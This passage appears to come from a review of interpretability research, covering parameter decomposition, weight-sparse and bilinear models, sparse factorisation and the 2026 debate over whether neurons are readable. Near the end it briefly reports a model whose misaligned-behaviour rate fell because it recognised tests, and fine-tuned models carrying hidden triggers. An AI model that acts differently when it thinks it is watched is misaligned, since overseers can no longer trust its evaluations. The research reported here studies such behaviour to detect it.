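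Vigouroux and Sharkey also swapped the output directions within two pairs of subcomponents, one pair in attention and one in an MLP layer. The model then completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", while its predictions on most other tokens barely changed. This is good evidence that the parts are real, because training did not optimise for such swaps and these were the only two pairs they tried.

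Short memorised phrases are an easy case, however. Facts about the world may be spread over more of the network, and a model may have several mechanisms for the same task. The decomposition could then find one mechanism and leave the others in Δ. Parts found this way may not match those from a full decomposition, because they describe only how the model processes the chosen text.

### Attempts on larger models

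When VPD's developers released it, they described parameter decomposition as more or less ready for models that people care about. But an October 2026 version of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* still gives 67 million parameters as the largest model size the method had reached.

Later work on models with billions of parameters has decomposed single matrices. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) tested VPD and a new method on one matrix from each of GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3-8B. The two methods' results differed clearly on the two larger models. In Gemma, a language model picked out the odd example 20% of the time for VPD's subcomponents, no better than chance, and 62% of the time for the new method's. VPD's subcomponents also overlapped much more in the tokens that activated them.

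Cao and colleagues argue that in a deep model, the final predictions provide too weak a signal for training parts in a middle layer. Their method trains the parts to reproduce the output of the weight matrix being split. It also ties each part to a feature of the model's activations, like those a sparse autoencoder finds, and uses the part only when that feature is active. Adding the local training signal to VPD improved its results, but the new method still did better. The comparison may understate what VPD can do, because it used 2 billion training tokens instead of 13 billion, and VPD is sensitive to its settings.

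The new method also recovered parts of the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small, including those that detect a repeated name and pass that signal to an inhibition head. But it drops VPD's requirement that unimportant parts be removable in any combination, after Cao and colleagues found that the terms enforcing it had mixed or negative effects. Without that requirement, training could produce narrow parts that fit the data but do not exist as separate mechanisms in the model.

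## Sparse and bilinear weights: models changed so that they can be read

Researchers use transcoders and parameter decomposition to look for better units in which to describe an ordinary trained model. Other researchers change the model so that its weights are easier to read. Some train a new model under a constraint, while others rewrite the weights of a trained one. In both cases, the explanation may apply to the more readable substitute but not to the model people use.

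### Training with nearly all weights at zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained transformers in which most weights are exactly zero. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few channels, the individual coordinates of the residual stream, which makes the model less likely to spread one concept over many channels. Sparsity also gives individual channels a meaning they lack in ordinary transformers, where rotating the whole stream changes nothing. In a sparse model, a rotation would make most of the zero weights nonzero.

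At each training step, the optimizer first updates all the weights. The procedure then keeps the weights in each matrix that are largest in absolute value and sets the rest to zero. A zeroed weight still receives gradients, so it can become nonzero again at a later step. The share of weights kept usually falls from 100% to its target over the first half of training, and in the sparsest models it ends at about 1 in 1,000.

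Gao and colleagues also allowed only a quarter of the activations at each point to be nonzero. They added one dense table of common token pairs, so that the sparse weights did not have to store which token usually follows which. Most of the models had eight layers and a stream of 2,048 dimensions, and all were trained on Python code. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) restricts only the activations and leaves the weights dense.

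### Pruning the model down to a circuit

The researchers wrote 20 tasks in which the model has to choose between two ways of continuing a piece of code, and looked for the smallest circuit that could do each one. A node in these circuits is a single neuron, a single query, key or value channel, or a read from or write to a single residual channel. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. These nodes are far smaller than the heads and MLP layers used in most circuit studies.

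The pruning method gives each node a number τ. If τ is positive, the node works normally. Otherwise its activation stays fixed at its average over the pretraining data. Gradient descent adjusts all the τ values to minimise

task loss + c × (number of nodes kept)

where c sets how much a smaller circuit is worth. Since switching a node on or off is a sudden step with no useful gradient, the method substitutes the gradient of a smooth curve. The usual target was a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 0.86.

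Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with similar pretraining loss. Removing only the nodes in a task's circuit severely damaged the sparse model's performance on that task. For a model of fixed size, making the weights sparser gave smaller circuits but a higher pretraining loss. A wider model with the same number of nonzero weights had smaller circuits and a lower loss.

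### How a sparse model closes a string

In one task, the model has to close a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The tokenizer treats (" and (' as single tokens. The complete circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and it works as follows:

1. The first MLP layer uses two neurons to turn the embeddings of these tokens into two signals in the residual stream. Channel 985 is positive on both tokens, so it detects an opening quote. Channel 460 is positive on (" and negative on (', so it records the type.
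2. A later attention head reads channel 985 into its key and channel 460 into its value.
3. At the last token, the head's query is a positive constant. Its attention score is therefore high only where the key is high, at the opening quote.
4. The head copies the value from that position. A positive result promotes a closing double quote and a negative one promotes a closing single quote.

Suppose the score is 6 at the opening quote and 0 at each of 20 other tokens. The softmax gives the quote e⁶/(e⁶ + 20), or about 95% of the attention. If the value is 1 for a double quote, −1 for a single quote and 0 elsewhere, the head outputs about 0.95 or −0.95.

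To check that the query is constant, Gao and colleagues fixed it at one value across the pretraining distribution. This raised the loss by 0.000026 nats, compared with 0.000147 when they set it to zero. The two neurons and the head's two channels have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and this circuit uses 9 of them. Because there are so few connections to follow, the researchers are optimistic that someone could understand the circuit without being told the task. The other 32 edges suggest that the same components also do something else.

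### Predicting a mistake from the circuit

A second circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. One head detects open brackets and averages this signal over all the tokens so far, and the model uses the average as a measure of nesting depth. A later head promotes the double bracket only if the average is high enough.

The circuit counts open brackets by averaging over tokens, so the result depends on the length of the input. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give 0.2, but two among 40 give 0.05, the same as one among 20. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would close a long nested list with a single bracket, and it did. When they put an unmatched bracket in a comment before a flat list, the model closed the list with two brackets. These tests used inputs unlike those used to find the circuit, and the long lists caused errors in the full,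 unpruned model. Long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability, which suggests that dense models may count brackets in a similar way.

This circuit is less tidy than the first. Its six channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and components that the researchers left out of their description add another 1,217 edges. The researchers doubt that anyone could trace the circuit without examples of the task.

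A third circuit tracks whether a variable is a set or a string. One head copies the variable's name onto the token that holds its value, and a later head finds that token by matching the name, much as an induction head finds a repeated token. Each of the three circuits took about a day of a researcher's time, and the team chose these tasks because their circuits looked simple.

### The cost, and a bridge to dense models

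Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of comparable capability, both to train and to run. Modern chips get most of their speed from multiplying solid blocks of numbers. On an Nvidia H100, the units that do this perform about 989 trillion operations per second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. Calculations with nonzero weights scattered through a matrix mostly cannot use the faster units. Gao and colleagues expect better software to narrow the gap but not close it, so they do not think anyone will train a frontier model this way. In November 2026, Barez and colleagues still called it a challenge to keep such models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

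A sparse model is therefore a substitute for the models people use. To connect the two kinds, Gao and colleagues trained sparse models alongside an existing dense one, with a "bridge" before each attention and MLP layer, which is a pair of learned maps that translate the dense model's activations into the sparse model's and back. The training objective favors matching the dense model's predictions when the computation starts in one model and finishes in the other.

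The researchers then changed a single node in a sparse model and translated the change into the dense one. In one test, a string opened with a double quote, and they set the node for quote type as if it had opened with a single quote. The dense model's probability of closing with a single quote rose steeply. In a second test, they changed a node that distinguishes lines such as "while True", which end in a colon, from lines such as "return True". The dense model became more likely to add a colon after "return True", but the effect was weaker.

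So the dense model has directions with roles similar to those of the two sparse nodes. But the dense model had only four layers, the team picked both nodes by hand, and training had pushed the two models to agree. The tests do not establish that the dense model computes these signals with the same circuit. Gao and colleagues suggest bridging large models only on narrow but important kinds of text, such as text involving deception or refusal, to save compute.

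### Small circuits can be wrong

Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the work with models trained on simple English stories. Sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense one on two of three tasks. On the third, only two of the sparse models did. But the pruned circuits often behaved differently from the models they came from:

- **A nonsense task.** Drori asked for a circuit that predicts "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name. Pruning found one with about 30 nodes and over 95% accuracy. The sensible version, with "he" and "she", needed about 10.
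- **A missing step.** In the full model, one head attends to the name in the sentence. In the pruned circuit it attends equally to every token, and still works because the only value channels left are ones that respond to names.
- **A changed meaning.** One node responded to male names in the full model but to female names in the pruned one.

The clearest test used prompts such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the right answer is "him". If the two names always have opposite genders, a circuit can use the gender of the first name or the opposite of the second name's gender. Only the first strategy works when both names have the same gender. The full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81 in such cases, so it must mostly use the first strategy. Drori ran the pruning 100 times with different random starts, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the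 resulting circuits used only the second strategy.

Drori blames the pruning method, not sparse training. The original experiments also set removed activations to their average, while Drori set them to zero because this gave smaller circuits. Drori later thought averages might have been more faithful, although they led to circuits of around 100 nodes for matching a pronoun to a name. The results therefore do not refute the three published circuits, but they show that small size and low task loss are not enough to confirm a circuit. The bracket circuit has better support because it correctly predicted mistakes by the unpruned model. In a reply to Drori, a researcher who works on parameter decomposition recommended removing random or adversarially chosen subsets of the discarded nodes, as that method does.

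### Describing one weight at a time

Pruning also requires someone to choose a task first. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, instead took individual weights and asked on which text each one matters. Their automated method has three steps:

1. Set the weight to zero and record where the model's predictions change most.
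2. Show those passages to another language model, which writes 100 short Python functions. Each function is a guess at a rule for where the weight matters, such as "the current token is a digit".
3. Restore the weight only where the rule applies, then only where it does not, and measure the loss each time.

Suppose removing the weight raises the loss by 0.010. Restoring it only where the rule applies reduces the rise to 0.002, which recovers 80% of the effect. Restoring it everywhere else instead reduces the rise only to 0.009, which recovers 10%. The rule's score is the smaller of 0.8 and 1 − 0.1, which is 0.8. A weight passes if its best rule scores at least 0.75 and applies to no more than half of all positions.

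A rule might fit only the text the language model used to write it, so Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested each weight's best rule on text the language model had not seen. The last column of the table counts only weights whose average score over ten further samples was reliably high. All percentages are of nonzero weights in MLP layers.

| Model | Passed on one unseen sample | Passed reliably on ten |
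|---|---|---|
| Sparse code model from Gao and colleagues | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The abstract's range of 12 to 31% for the sparse models matches neither column. The rates changed by up to about 30 percentage points depending on which language model wrote the rules. The order of the four models stayed the same, so the ranking is more trustworthy than any one rate.

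Drori's two models provide the fairest comparison because they share an architecture. About 98% of the sparse model's weights are zero, so 1,000 of its weights would include about 20 that are not. At the rates in the last column, about two of those 20 would have a reliable rule and 18 would not. In the dense model, 15 of 1,000 weights would have a reliable rule and 985 would not. Sparse training therefore helps mostly by leaving far fewer weights to explain.

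The rules can split a neuron's role into parts. One neuron in the code model responds to numbers, and the rules for its nine input weights include separate ones for one-, two- and three-digit numbers. But most rules only check the current token or its neighbour. None could express a condition such as "inside an open string", which the string-closing circuit depends on. A rule also describes only when a weight matters, not what it computes.

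### Removing the nonlinearity

Bilinear layers make a model easier to read by changing its formula, while leaving the weights dense. In an ordinary MLP layer, the effect of one input on the output depends on which neurons the other inputs have activated. As *Weight-based interpretability*, a short summary of the research on bilinear layers, explains, the only way to find out what a ReLU does is to give it an input. In *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (2024), Pearce, Dooms and colleagues replace the nonlinear function with a multiplication:

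g(x) = (Wx) ⊙ (Vx), output = P g(x)

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Many current language models already multiply two such vectors, but they first pass one of them through a nonlinear function. The bilinear version leaves that function out.

Each hidden unit a is now the product of two weighted sums of the inputs. Multiplying out the brackets gives output k as

outputₖ = Σᵢ Σⱼ Bₖᵢⱼ xᵢ xⱼ, where Bₖᵢⱼ = Σₐ Pₖₐ Wₐᵢ Vₐⱼ

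The array B is a third-order tensor, with one index for the output and two for the inputs. Each entry is the weight on one pair of inputs for one output. B is computed from the layer's weights alone and describes the layer exactly for every input.

To explain one output direction u, Pearce and colleagues add up the slices of B in proportion to u, which gives a single matrix Q. Because xᵢxⱼ equals xⱼxᵢ, they can average Q with its transpose without changing the output. The result is symmetric, so it has real eigenvalues λᵢ and perpendicular eigenvectors eᵢ, and

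output along u = Σᵢ λᵢ (eᵢ · x)²

Each eigenvector is an input pattern that contributes to the output separately, with no cross terms. The pattern raises the output if its eigenvalue is positive and lowers it if its eigenvalue is negative.

Take a layer that computes x₁x₂, which is large only if both inputs are. Its matrix has eigenvalues of 1/2 and −1/2, and the formula becomes

x₁x₂ = (x₁ + x₂)²/4 − (x₁ − x₂)²/4

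If only one input is 1, both terms are 1/4 and cancel. If both inputs are 1, the first term is 1 and the second is 0. One large positive and one large negative eigenvalue can therefore indicate a test for whether two inputs are both present.

Pearce and colleagues found this pattern in a sparse autoencoder feature from a six-layer language model trained on children's stories. The feature is active on words like "not" and promotes positive words such as "good". Its matrix had two outlying eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66. The feature becomes active when a negation coincides with features that promote negative words, so the layer responds to "not bad" by promoting positive words. When the feature was active, the two eigenvectors alone predicted its strength with a correlation of 0.76. The researchers picked this example by hand, but in models of up to 16 layers, two eigenvectors gave a correlation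 above 0.75 for most features.

In networks that recognise handwritten digits, only a few eigenvalues were large, and many of the leading eigenvectors resembled pen strokes. For the digit 5, the two eigenvectors with the largest positive eigenvalues detected the top stroke at different positions. The leading eigenvectors of separately trained networks had cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9, which is good evidence of universality in this simple case. Pearce and colleagues also used the eigenvectors, without running the network on any images, to design patterns that made it misread digits.

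Bilinear layers reduce training efficiency much less than sparse weights do. In the language models that Pearce and colleagues trained, bilinear layers reached the same loss as standard gated layers in the same training time, and a slightly worse loss on the same amount of data. If a developer deployed a bilinear model, the tensor would describe the model in use rather than a substitute, but it cannot describe existing models whose MLP layers contain a nonlinear function.

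The method also covers only one MLP layer at a time and leaves out attention. Two consecutive layers can multiply four inputs together, so a single tensor for a deep model would be enormous. In deep models, researchers still need a sparse autoencoder to supply meaningful output directions, which makes the analysis depend on data again. Because eigenvectors must be perpendicular, they may not match overlapping features.

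### Factorising a model that already exists

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, start from a finished dense model and approximate a weight matrix W as the product of two sparse matrices:

W ≈ AB

Each column of A and the matching row of B form one unit, which reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. Like the subcomponents in parameter decomposition, each unit is a rank-one matrix.

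With a limited number of nonzero entries, AB cannot match W in every direction. The method therefore records some of the inputs h that the matrix receives on real text and minimises the average of

‖hW − hAB‖²

Errors in directions that the inputs rarely use then incur only a small penalty. An alternating procedure improves A while holding B fixed, then B while holding A fixed. It needs little data because it does not train a new network.

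Yan and colleagues replaced one MLP matrix in each of several models with factors that had half as many nonzero entries as the original. The table shows how many tokens each method used to build the replacements they compared. They changed parameter decomposition so that it trains to reproduce the matrix's output, because the usual version, which trains on the model's final predictions, never became accurate enough.

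| Model | Sparse factors | Transcoders | Parameter decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 16,384 | 2 million | 4 million |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 2,048 | 25 million | 17 million |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 2,048 | 67 to 134 million | 200 million |

On tasks such as choosing the right name or pronoun, circuits made from the sparse factors also needed fewer connections. In one GPT-2 test, a greater-than circuit from a sparser factorisation had 12,303 connections, compared with 184,320 for a transcoder. Counting connections favours sparse factors because each transcoder unit connects to all 3,840 inputs and outputs of the matrix. The transcoder circuit therefore has only 48 units. When Yan and colleagues counted units instead, the sparse factors usually kept their advantage, but less consistently. The results were mixed when the methods replaced a whole MLP layer, which is what transcoders normally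 do.

Yan and colleagues also replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small. The errors added up, and the loss reached 3.90. Fine-tuning the nonzero entries lowered it to 3.44, about the same as the 3.45 of a sparse model they trained from scratch with the same number of nonzero weights. The factorisation and fine-tuning used 20.6 million tokens and the sparse model used 2.9 billion, but the first figure excludes the text GPT-2 was originally trained on. The sparse model kept 32% of its weights, compared with 0.1% in the sparsest models of Gao and colleagues, so this was not a test against Gao and colleagues' most readable models.

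Sparse factors come from the weights of the model people use, so they are closer to it than a sparse model trained from scratch. They are still an approximation, and fine-tuning moves them further from the original. The units depend on the data, the starting point and the chosen sparsity, so another run could produce different ones. The test on Qwen3.5-27B covered only one matrix, so it gives little evidence about whether the method could explain the whole model.

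One version uses no data and makes AB as close to W as possible. When AB had a quarter as many nonzero entries as the original GPT-2 matrix, this version's relative error was 0.37, compared with 0.42 for the version that uses data, but it changed the model's predictions more. Its units still produced small circuits for several tasks. Since this version needs only a checkpoint's weights, Yan and colleagues suggest using it to follow circuits through training, but have not yet tried this.

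## The 2026 dispute over whether neurons can be read directly

Transcoders, parameter decomposition and sparse training are all based on the view that an ordinary model's neurons are the wrong units for reading its algorithm. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire challenged that view in the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata, a main author of *Zoom In*, which made the polysemantic cat-and-car neuron famous, now argues that the field misread its evidence, including the examples he helped find. If most neurons do have functions that people can understand, researchers can study a network directly instead of first training a second model to untangle it.

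### The car and the dogs

One of those examples is a circuit in InceptionV1 that Cammarata and Chris Olah found in 2019. A feature for cars in one layer seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons in the next. They took this as superposition, in which the network had stored "car" as a pattern of activity across the dog neurons that later neurons could recover.

Suppose a network has three dog neurons, each for a different breed. A dog activates one of them at strength 1, while a car activates all three at 0.5. A later neuron could recover the car information by adding up the three activations and responding only to totals above 1.2, which would exclude dogs. If no later neuron does anything like this, the network gains nothing from storing the car in the dog neurons.

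Cammarata now reports that nothing reads the combination, and attributes the connections to ordinary generalisation and composition. The best-known demonstration of superposition in a real network's weights may therefore have been a mistake. He also knows of no other published circuit with the right shape.

Other evidence came from InceptionV1's last layer, where almost no neurons were easy to interpret. Cammarata blames the architecture, which he says made the late layers overflow, and weak tools that made them look harder to interpret than they were. He retrained the network with later architectural improvements designed to help deep layers learn, keeping the size and training data the same. In the retrained network, 99 to 100% of last-layer neurons were easy to interpret.

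Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. This is a more direct test, because superposition is supposed to happen when a network runs out of room, so smaller networks should combine more unrelated concepts in single neurons. Instead, he found that neurons in small versions covered broader concepts. A single neuron might respond to many kinds of car, while a larger version had separate neurons for particular cars.

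These results count against superposition as the explanation for this image classifier, but the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues do store more features than they have dimensions. The dispute is over how often large trained networks do the same in their neurons. "Easy to interpret" is a matter of judgement, and Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis.

### How a neuron acquires several jobs

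Cammarata attributes most of the remaining polysemanticity to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron's role grows offshoots, as a branch does. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" at all. Earlier checkpoints show how detecting the phrase grew out of detecting the letters. Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think the two roles were unrelated.

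The original InceptionV1 architecture still produces messy late layers, but even there, the least legible neurons he could find had expanded into neighbouring concepts. Under superposition, a neuron's functions could be combined almost arbitrarily, so knowing one would reveal little about the others. If the functions grow out of each other, their combination is informative.

People can often connect two unrelated things after the fact, which weakens this explanation. A more convincing test would be to predict a neuron's future offshoots from an early checkpoint, or to check whether judges who don't know the answer can tell a neuron's real offshoots from randomly chosen ones.

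### A gated neuron and its two poles

Many current language models, including the Qwen models in this dispute, use gated neurons. Such a neuron reads the residual stream x along two learned directions, g and u, and writes along a third, w:

a = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x), output = a w

SiLU(z) is z/(1 + e^(−z)), a smooth variant of ReLU. It leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and shrinks large negative ones almost to zero, so the first factor acts as a gate.

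If g · x is 4, the first factor is about 3.9. When u · x is 2, the activation is then about 7.9, and the neuron adds 7.9w to the stream. When u · x is −2, the neuron subtracts 7.9w. If g · x is −4, the first factor is only −0.07, and the neuron writes very little for either value of u · x. The positive and negative activations are the neuron's two poles. Different inputs can produce them, so each pole can have a different function.

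In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and about 2 to 4% are not yet understood. Earlier results looked far worse. In 2023, Anthropic researchers gave the median neuron of a one-layer model 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

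The new percentages depend on what counts as one job for a neuron and on how weak an activation has to be before the auditor ignores it. For example, one neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages, steam engines and other technology of the period. The tools can also mislead. Some of this neuron's apparently unrelated activations were predictions that "boat" would come next, which the tool missed because it analyzed only earlier text. Cammarata himself treats the figures as a rough guide.

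Counting poles instead of neurons also makes the result look better. If 90% of poles have one main job and a neuron's two poles are independent, only 81% of neurons have one main job at each pole. Even in those neurons, the two jobs may be unrelated.

### How many neurons a token needs

A companion paper in November, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested the idea more systematically on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In such a model, a router sends each token to a few of many small MLP blocks, called experts. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B also has a shared expert that processes every token.

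For each token, the researchers kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neuron activations in each layer's chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero. The loss rose by only 2.9%. Different tokens activate different neurons, so this doesn't mean that 92.2% of the neurons are unnecessary.

Whether 2.9% is a small rise is also debatable. In the four-layer model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, a rise of about 5% returned the loss to its level after 27% of pretraining. The two models are very different, but a small percentage rise in loss can evidently represent a lot of learning.

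inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a post on the forum LessWrong, asked whether the result holds in other models. The group behind the post tested 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters, 17 of them dense and six mixture-of-experts. They fixed the allowed rise in loss at 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model had to keep. The table shows the smallest and largest model in each dense family.

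| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The share of neurons needed fell with model size in all four families. In Gemma 3 it dropped from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed rose about 20-fold. A complete account of one token would therefore have to cover many more neurons in a larger model.

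The group also redid the neuron count for the model that Tigges and colleagues had tested. That experiment had left the shared expert intact and had not counted its neurons. Including them raises the share of active neurons kept from 7.8% to about 18%. When the group ranked all the active neurons together, keeping 12% was enough to stay within the same rise in loss.

Neurons in a mixture-of-experts model can also look more selective than they are, because each expert receives only the tokens that the router sends it. In two such models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of their apparent selectivity therefore came from sorting the tokens. The group has not run this check on the Qwen model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself.

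The group's results challenge the hope that readable neurons would make the whole computation short enough to read. They don't contradict Cammarata's claim that individual neurons are understandable, because a model could need 286,000 neurons for a token and each neuron could still have a clear function. The group plans a labelling study to test the 90% figure.

### Descriptions that predict activity

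A sparse circuit may still contain neurons that no one can describe. To test whether the remaining neurons could be described, Tigges and colleagues traced the circuits around each one to find which earlier neurons activate it and which later ones use its output. They then grouped each neuron's activations by these connections instead of by the topic of the text. Each group is a "mode", or computational role.

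This can reveal that a neuron has a single role even though it responds to several unlike phrases. If the same later neurons always use its output in the same way, the phrases may belong together. Most neurons had only one mode, or one with far more causal effect than the others. Some were genuinely polysemantic, such as a neuron for Colorado that also had a rare mode for tornadoes.

AI agents then experimented on the neurons and wrote a description of each, which the researchers tested in three ways:

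- **Detection.** A judge model used the description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- **Simulation.** A model used the description to predict strong activations token by token. Putting these predictions in place of the ablated neuron undid 73% of the damage that could be undone.
- **Synthesis.** A model wrote new text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

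The first test is fairly easy because it uses random text for comparison. The description "chemistry" alone could separate chemistry passages from random ones without identifying what the neuron responds to within them. The simulation test is stricter because the predictions have to perform the neuron's function in the model. The synthesis test helps show that a description isn't just a summary of the passages used to write it.

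These results mostly concern strong activations. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their downstream influence when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. But *Neurons Speak in Ranges* reports that even the neurons most strongly associated with a concept are consistently polysemantic, with different concepts tending to occupy different ranges of activation strength. A description of a neuron's top range could therefore be accurate but omit other concepts. This matters less if the model makes little use of the weaker ranges, and the small increase in loss after pruning suggests that this is often the case.

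The descriptions may also miss what matters most for safety. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), a LessWrong post by testingthewaters, praised the work but contrasted it with the field's original aim of explaining, and if possible anticipating, unexpected behaviour in new situations. High accuracy on ordinary text doesn't establish that a description will hold in those situations. The post also noted that nobody outside the leading laboratories can check whether the methods work on models with private architectures.

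### What a neuron writes

Most attempts to label neurons rely on the inputs that activate them. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) also examined what a neuron adds to the residual stream. They did the work in Anthropic's fellowship programme and answered three common objections to studying neurons.

The first objection is that a single neuron can respond to unrelated inputs. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one neuron is active both on a prompt about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and on one about who wrote the Gospel of John. It adds "John" in both cases, through its negative pole, although its inputs seem to mix hacking with the Bible. An automated description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention the name. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

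This figure and Cammarata's 90% measure different things, so they aren't comparable. The John neuron passes the output test however many unrelated Johns activate it. That test is often the useful one for tracing a circuit, since later components receive only what the neuron writes. But it wouldn't explain why the neuron activated, or reveal unexpected inputs that might activate it in future.

Shone and Dunlap used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, to interpret neurons' outputs. A Jacobian is a matrix that records how each number in one vector changes with each number in another. The J-lens averages these matrices over many token positions to read out the concepts a model represents in its middle layers. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that some positions contribute very noisy gradients that corrupt this average, and released a version that handles them better. Some neurons' outputs may therefore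 be harder to read than the examples suggest.

The second objection is that representations change from layer to layer, which would make it hard to relate distant neurons. Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most layers. This matters because virtual weights would be hard to interpret if a direction's meaning changed completely between the earlier neuron and the later one.

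The third objection is that facts are spread over many neurons. Shone and Dunlap agree that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but they found that these neurons generally represent related concepts. A fact spread over many neurons can therefore still be read, though doing so takes more work.

Their second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tests whether neurons are useful for safety work. Shone and Dunlap describe each neuron as a "context-gated steering vector" because it writes along one fixed direction. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Neurons chosen without labelled examples generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. These neurons steered behaviour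 about as well as trained methods.

Shone and Dunlap also compared neurons in fine-tuned models with the same neurons in the original models. Other researchers had trained the fine-tuned models to have hidden triggers or other unwanted behaviour. Shone and Dunlap concluded that fine-tuning reuses functions the neurons acquired in pretraining, which fits the earlier evidence that further training can strengthen existing circuits. The comparison also helped an auditor find the hidden behaviour.

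In another case study, they tested methods meant to make a model forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and examining the neurons helped to show how.

### From readable neurons to circuits

To explain a circuit, a small set of active, well-labelled neurons must also be sufficient, meaning that it reproduces the behaviour when the rest of the model is ablated. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoders, and they use gradients to trace circuits through the neurons. According to inneratom-ai, earlier work at the research laboratory Transluce showed that neuron circuits can be sparse and faithful.

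Li and Subramani found that neuron circuits change greatly between prompts, so a circuit for one prompt may still be of little use for the next. Good descriptions might help by showing that different neurons play the same role. For example, neurons for two different cities could both take part in a general method for recalling places. But someone would have to demonstrate that method with more than a list of labelled neurons.

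MLP neurons also leave out attention. Since several heads can share one computation, heads may not be natural units even if neurons are.

Even if neurons are readable, the connections between them may not be. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that well-trained models operating near full capacity compress features in the residual stream but not in their neurons. Linsefors reasons that superposition everywhere would create too much interference, that correcting the errors is probably not worthwhile, and that the stream needs compression much more than the neurons do. Linsefors also cites the VPD decomposition, which found fewer active MLP subcomponents than the model has MLP neurons. This is weak support because VPD's training penalises the use of many subcomponents, and the ones it finds don't account for everything the model does.

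If Linsefors is right, both sides of the dispute are partly correct. Researchers could study neurons without first separating them into features, but the neurons would still communicate through a crowded residual stream. A large virtual weight between two clearly labelled neurons could be interference, like the one from "IN" to "utions", so researchers reading the weights would have to find out which connections the model uses.

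### Two laboratories change their priorities

While Goodfire's researchers were becoming more optimistic, two of the largest interpretability teams moved away from trying to reverse engineer models completely. Google DeepMind's team announced its change in December 2025. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) wrote that they were disappointed by the progress of ambitious reverse engineering, including their own. The paper's authors include Neel Nanda and Bilal Chughtai, who had worked out the algorithms for modular addition and permutations in small networks.

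They give several reasons why near-complete reverse engineering still seems far off. Superposition can spread features over several layers, and learned dictionaries leave errors that show no sign of going away. Models can compensate for an ablation, which makes causal experiments hard to interpret. Long reasoning, random sampling and tool use add complexity. Models designed to be interpretable, such as those with sparse weights, show no sign of becoming efficient enough for frontier use.

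The team now chooses problems that matter for making advanced AI go well and measures progress on "proxy tasks", concrete tests that stand in for the real goal. Its main example comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0%, partly because the model had become much better at recognising tests. When the researchers subtracted a steering vector for this awareness, the rate rose to about 8%. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better, despite years of work on them.

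DeepMind's researchers say they made the opposite mistake in 2024, when they judged sparse autoencoders mainly by how accurately they reconstructed activations with few active units. The researchers could not tell from better scores on that measure what the autoencoders were good for. They had also expected classifiers built from autoencoder features to work better on unfamiliar data, but this mostly turned out to be false.

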